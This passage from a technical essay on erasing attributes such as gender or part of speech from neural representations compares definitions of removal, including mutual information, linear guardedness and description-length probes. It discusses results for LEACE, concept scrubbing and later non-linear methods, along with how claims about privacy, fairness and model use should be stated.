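where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

In the example with 100,000 codes, suppose the probe memorises the list and both sides update it after every person. Encoding an attribute takes 1 bit the first time its code appears and no bits afterwards. The first 1,000 attributes take about 995 bits, almost 1 bit each, but a million take only about 100,000 bits. If one coordinate of R were a plain copy of A, a suitable probe would need only a handful of bits in either case.

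Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo's vectors for about 950,000 words. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. The other was a *control task*, in which every distinct word had a randomly chosen tag that a probe could only memorise.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
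| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points and the code lengths by a factor of more than five.

Part of the code's length comes from learning the rule, and the rest comes from what remains unpredictable afterwards. Voita and Titov estimate the first part by subtracting the final probe's log loss from the total. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) justifies this rigorously by proving that the difference is an upper bound on a form of description length for the trained network's parameters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets the same quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a simple model is one that needs few examples. *Preliminary Insights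 in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses description-length probes alongside LEACE to study a forecasting model, and checks that the probes compress the real labels but not those of a control task.

A long code doesn't show that an attribute is absent. Voita and Titov note that the expected saving over sending the attributes without R can't exceed the mutual information, so the saving is another lower limit on it. The code length also depends on the learner, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out. In the earlier example with a product of 50 unknown signs, a network may need nearly a full bit per person, while Gaussian elimination soon needs almost none.

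A test of removal needs as many labelled examples as an attacker could obtain. A hospital that receives edited X-ray vectors may have tens of thousands of labelled images of its own, so a test with 1,000 would be weak evidence of what that hospital could learn.

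## Which definition fits which claim

How much labelled data an attacker could obtain is one of several facts about observers that decide which definition a claim needs. It also matters what they can compute, what else they know about the people concerned, and how long the vectors will stay in circulation. Five common claims differ in these respects:

| Claim | Who observes R | Definition that fits |
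|---|---|---|
| "These vectors are safe to publish" | Anyone, for as long as copies exist | Mutual information at or provably near zero, allowing for what recipients already know |
| "Our classifier can't pick up gender from these vectors" | One known kind of model | Guardedness against that kind of model |
| "The language model doesn't use this concept" | The model's own later layers | Guardedness against everything those layers can compute |
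| "Our decisions are fair" | The system that makes the decisions | A condition on the decisions themselves |
| "Gender is gone" | Everyone | Zero mutual information |

### Published vectors

A hospital that publishes vectors can't choose who analyzes them. In their chest X-ray study, He and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the attribute for some of the released vectors. The attacker can then train a classifier directly on the edited vectors, so keeping the details of the edit secret does not help much.

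The hospital therefore needs I(R;A) = 0 or a proven upper bound close to zero. If recipients will also have the diagnoses, the relevant quantity is I(R;A|Y), the information the vector adds about the attribute once the diagnosis is known. Because of conditional leakage, a useful release can't make both quantities zero when the diagnosis and the attribute are associated, so the hospital has to choose which one its guarantee covers. A cryptographic guarantee is weaker than either because it can stop holding while copies are still in circulation.

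Nobody can prove such a limit from data alone for ordinary vectors with hundreds of continuous coordinates. The hospital could reduce R to a few values or add enough noise to guarantee the limit. It could also keep the vectors private and return only predictions. If it publishes the full vectors, it can report which attacks failed and how much data the attackers had, but it can't call the vectors safe against every attacker.

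An edit can even make a release more revealing, particularly if it treats each group differently. Suppose R is a whole number, such as a pixel's brightness, that averages 10 for men and 10.6 for women. Adding 0.3 to every man's value and subtracting 0.3 from every woman's makes both averages 10.3. But every man's value now ends in .3 and every woman's in .7, so anyone can tell them apart.

Quirke and Belrose (2025) saw a similar effect in practice in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They trained classifiers on images edited with QLEACE, a method they derived that applies a different transformation to each class so that all classes have the same averages and covariances. After about 16 passes through the data, some modern networks reached a lower loss than networks trained on the original images. The researchers attribute this to class information that the edit added, and they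 urge caution with quadratic erasure.

### One known classifier

If a company feeds the vectors only into its own profession classifier and then deletes them, V needs to contain only the rules that this classifier could learn. If the classifier is a logistic regression, linear guardedness is enough, at least on the data used to fit the edit.

If the classifier's weights will never change, the company doesn't need guardedness and can measure that one model's decisions. Guardedness becomes useful when the company plans to retrain, because training can search the whole class of classifiers and find one that uses remaining gender information to do the task better.

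The protection applies to the classifier's input. Someone who reads the predicted professions is a second observer, and for yes/no decisions, the accuracy-based definition from Ravfogel and colleagues limits what they can learn. That result does not apply with 28 professions, and choosing the highest softmax score can reveal an attribute that linear observers cannot recover from the scores.

The company can check the labels directly, however, because there are only 28 of them. If the classifier assigned 100,000 new biographies evenly among the professions, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true share of women for every label within about 3 percentage points of the observed share, with 95% confidence. The counts would probably show that the labels reveal gender, because most surgeons in Bias in Bios are men and an accurate classifier will mostly give the label "surgeon" to men. The company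 could then say that a logistic regression can't predict gender from its vectors, but not that the classifier's output is unrelated to gender.

Even the first statement holds only under the current arrangement. The company needs a new guarantee if it replaces the logistic regression with a neural network or gives stored vectors to a contractor.

### Whether a model uses a concept

Interpretability researchers often ask whether a language model uses a concept, such as part of speech (noun, verb and so on), when it predicts words. A successful probe doesn't show that it does, because hidden states contain a lot of information that the model may never use. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. The erasure did the most damage at layer 11, although previous work had found that linear probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers.

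Their argument for using erasure is that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states carry information about it. So if no rule in V can predict the concept from those states, the model can't be using it, provided that V is "expressive enough relative to" the model. The observer here is the rest of the network, so V must contain every rule the remaining layers can compute.

After an edit to a single layer, later layers might recompute the concept from what remains. *Concept scrubbing*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the input to later layers, so they fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last, fitting each one to the states produced with all earlier edits applied.

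They scrubbed part of speech from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens and tested them on another 4 million, using part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at each layer. The table gives the models' log loss in bits per byte. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies, not context.

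| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had little effect, while LEACE increased the loss by a factor of 2.5 to 5.6. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

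That conclusion seems right, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing only part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model do worse than that, so the edits probably also disrupted the later layers in other ways. An older linear method, SAL, raised the loss of LLaMA 7B to 3.24 bits, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. The researchers infer that SAL does more unintended damage and would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may also exaggerate it, but by less.

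The random control matches only the number of deleted directions, so it does not settle this. Directions that correlate with part of speech probably account for much more of the variation in the hidden states than random ones do, so deleting them changes the states more.

The experiment would also have been much less informative if the loss had stayed the same. A rise in loss suggests that the model was using what the edit removed, even if the edit removed only the linear part. But if the loss does not rise, the model may still be using the concept, because its non-linear layers can read information that linear predictors miss.

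### Later tests of scrubbing and single-layer erasure

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated this type of single-layer test on BERT, which predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any erasure. Erasing detailed part-of-speech tags with LEACE reduced accuracy to 71.0%, and erasing 12 coarse tags reduced it to 90.2%. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94% in both cases. Erasing the coarse tags mainly affected words such as determiners and conjunctions. Accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on determiners but did not change on verbs.

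The same comparison shows why a control is necessary. The repeated deletion procedure from *Null It Out* removed 779 directions to erase grammatical relations, and accuracy fell to 8.7%. Deleting 779 random directions reduced accuracy further, to 4.7%, so the first drop was not evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the erased models the correct tags, and accuracy rose to about 97%. They take this as evidence that the missing tags had caused the drop. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tags, because adding them required a change to the model that by itself reduced accuracy to about 1% or less. Part of the recovery must therefore come from repairing that damage.

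In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower concepts. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small Transformers to translate English sentences into Japanese. Phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects in the training sentences, but described indirect objects in the test sentences, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". Kumon and Yanaka found a part of the network that translated 91% of the test sentences correctly on its own.

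Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced that accuracy to almost zero. Scrubbing only the boundaries for described indirect objects reduced it much less, and Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the network partly relied on a method that doesn't follow the grammar. But the network could instead have read the same boundaries from a non-linear trace left after scrubbing. They consider this effect negligible, partly because linear probes failed after scrubbing, but linear probes would fail whether or not such a trace existed. The drop to almost zero after scrubbing all the boundaries is better evidence that the effect is small, since it suggests that this network encodes most of the grammar it uses linearly.

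*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a better-matched control. It compares LEACE with random edits of equal energy, which match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. Erasing negation at BERT's layer 11 shrank the distance between paired test sentences by about 10%, while random edits had almost no effect. But the edits failed three of the 11 checks of whether they were specific to their concepts.

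*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) applies scrubbing to gender in speech-recognition models. *LIBERTy* (2026) is a benchmark for the kind of inference used in all of these studies. It estimates a concept's effect as the change in a model's predictions after LEACE erases the concept, and evaluates such estimates against counterfactual texts in which the concept itself differs.

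These experiments edit models that are already trained. A model trained with scrubbing in place might instead learn to encode the concept non-linearly, and Quirke and Belrose have indirect evidence that it could. They trained image classifiers on pictures after using LEACE to erase the class label, and the networks still learned, though more slowly. On pictures with normalised pixels, the online code length, which measures how hard the labels are to learn, rose by about 19% for a simple network but only 2% for ConvNeXt, a modern one. So a claim that a model does not use a concept should not rest on linear erasure if training continues after the edit.

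### Fair decisions

If I(R;A) = 0, every decision based on R alone satisfies demographic parity, but linear guardedness does not ensure this. A company can also satisfy demographic parity by selecting the same share of each group, without erasing anything. The decisions are therefore the direct evidence for a claim about fairness.

Demographic parity is also only one meaning of fairness. Suppose again that 30% of one group and 70% of another qualify for a loan, and a bank approves 50% of each. If it chooses as accurately as it can, it approves every qualified person in the first group but only 71% of the qualified people in the second. This violates *equalised odds*, the condition that equally qualified people have the same chance of approval whatever their group.

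The gap that *LEACE* reports for the profession classifier is of this second kind, so even perfect erasure would not guarantee that it falls to zero. When the task is associated with the attribute, no useful score can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds. Simai and colleagues write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", and warn that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

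### The claim that a concept is gone

The unqualified claim "gender is gone" means that I(R;A) = 0. For vectors from a language model, the evidence almost never supports it.

People also claim that whole models have "unlearned" a topic. In this case, the observer may have the model's weights and be able to train it further. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies small two-layer networks, in which researchers can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. It distinguishes methods that remove knowledge of a concept from methods that only inhibit its expression, and tests how easily further training brings the knowledge back. A developer who has tested only the model's answers can say that the model no longer expresses the knowledge under those tests, but not that the knowledge is gone.

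### What erasure should aim for

Akbari and colleagues take protection against all adversaries as the goal, which suits published vectors because anyone may attack them.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues defend linear erasure as simple and tractable. Non-linear edits fitted with one kernel had failed against other kernels, whereas the linear problem has an exact solution. They also cite interpretability research finding that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, so removing the linear part may be enough to stop a network from using a feature. This second argument is about how a network uses its own hidden states. It doesn't cover an outside attacker, who can train any model on the vectors.

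Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness only relative to a named class of observers and a tolerance ε. They say researchers should assess it "with extreme care" even when the downstream model is log-linear. Supporters of either information-theoretic or computationally bounded removal could accept a requirement to name the observers and the tolerance, because it doesn't set a minimum strength for the claim.

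The dispute over goals partly depends on what is achievable. Several methods from 2026 cast doubt on the conjecture in *LEACE* that no tractable edit can stop a general non-linear adversary without damaging the vectors, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. Obliviator reduced its attackers' accuracy to about chance, and the method from Simai and colleagues came close to that while losing much less profession accuracy.

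*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) also reports little damage to other content. Its method trains a neural probe to predict the attribute and moves each vector to weaken that prediction, but only along directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary. This is meant to preserve the vectors' other content by keeping them close to natural ones. A version without this restriction left much more of the attribute recoverable and often did too much damage.

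The experiments covered 13 language models with three attributes each, including gender. After LEACE, a newly trained neural network still predicted the attribute more accurately than always guessing its most common value, by 18.6 percentage points on average. After the paper's strongest variant, that lead averaged about zero in the 37 of 39 cases where the loss of accuracy on a second attribute, such as profession, could be kept to 3 points or less.

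These results make it hard to argue that non-linear erasure must ruin the vectors in practice, but they don't refute the conjecture, which concerns adversaries of every kind. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage with one kind of small network, similar to the probes that guide their edit, and acknowledge that this is no guarantee. They also chose how far to run the edit using its score on the same test data they report, which biases the reported leakage downward. Simai and colleagues' method left traces of race that some tests could detect. Their theorem assumes that the vector combines the attribute with independent content. This is a much looser requirement than knowing the data's origin in detail, but it is still an assumption about how the data arose.

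The argument for the conjecture also has a gap, because an edit can prevent efficient observers without the key from recovering an encrypted attribute while leaving it in the vector. The conjecture is therefore most plausible for observers who have unlimited computation or the key. The question remains open for ordinary attackers, and the 2026 results are a good reason to keep working on it.

The new methods could also improve tests of whether a model uses a concept. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator can change the number of coordinates, so its output may not fit back into the model. Their edit keeps that number the same, which would allow a non-linear version of scrubbing.

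### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim names the class of observers, the loss that measures their success, and the tolerance. It also specifies the data behind the claim, the side information that observers may have, and the later processing that it covers. For gender in the BERT vectors after LEACE, these are:

| Part | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Observer class | Linear predictors |
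| Loss | Any non-negative convex loss, such as log loss, but not accuracy |
| Tolerance | Zero |
| Data | The biographies used to fit the edit |
| Side information | None, so the observer does not know the person's profession |
| Later processing | Linear transformations of the vector only |

"Gender has been removed" could then become any of three claims.

1. "On the biographies used to fit the edit, no linear predictor that sees only the edited vector has a lower log loss for the recorded binary gender than the best predictor that ignores it." The algebra of LEACE proves this.

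2. "On new biographies, none of four kinds of trained attacker, including neural networks and nearest neighbours, guessed gender from the edited vector alone with more than 57% accuracy. Always guessing 'man' is right 53.7% of the time." The results from Simai and colleagues support this. It extends to new people and non-linear attackers, but only to the attackers that the researchers trained.

3. "With 95% confidence, no observer can guess gender from R with more than 53.6% accuracy, however it processes R, unless it has other information that bears on gender." The earlier example of a representation with four values and 20,000 people supports a claim of this kind. Nobody has proved one for edited BERT vectors with hundreds of continuous coordinates.
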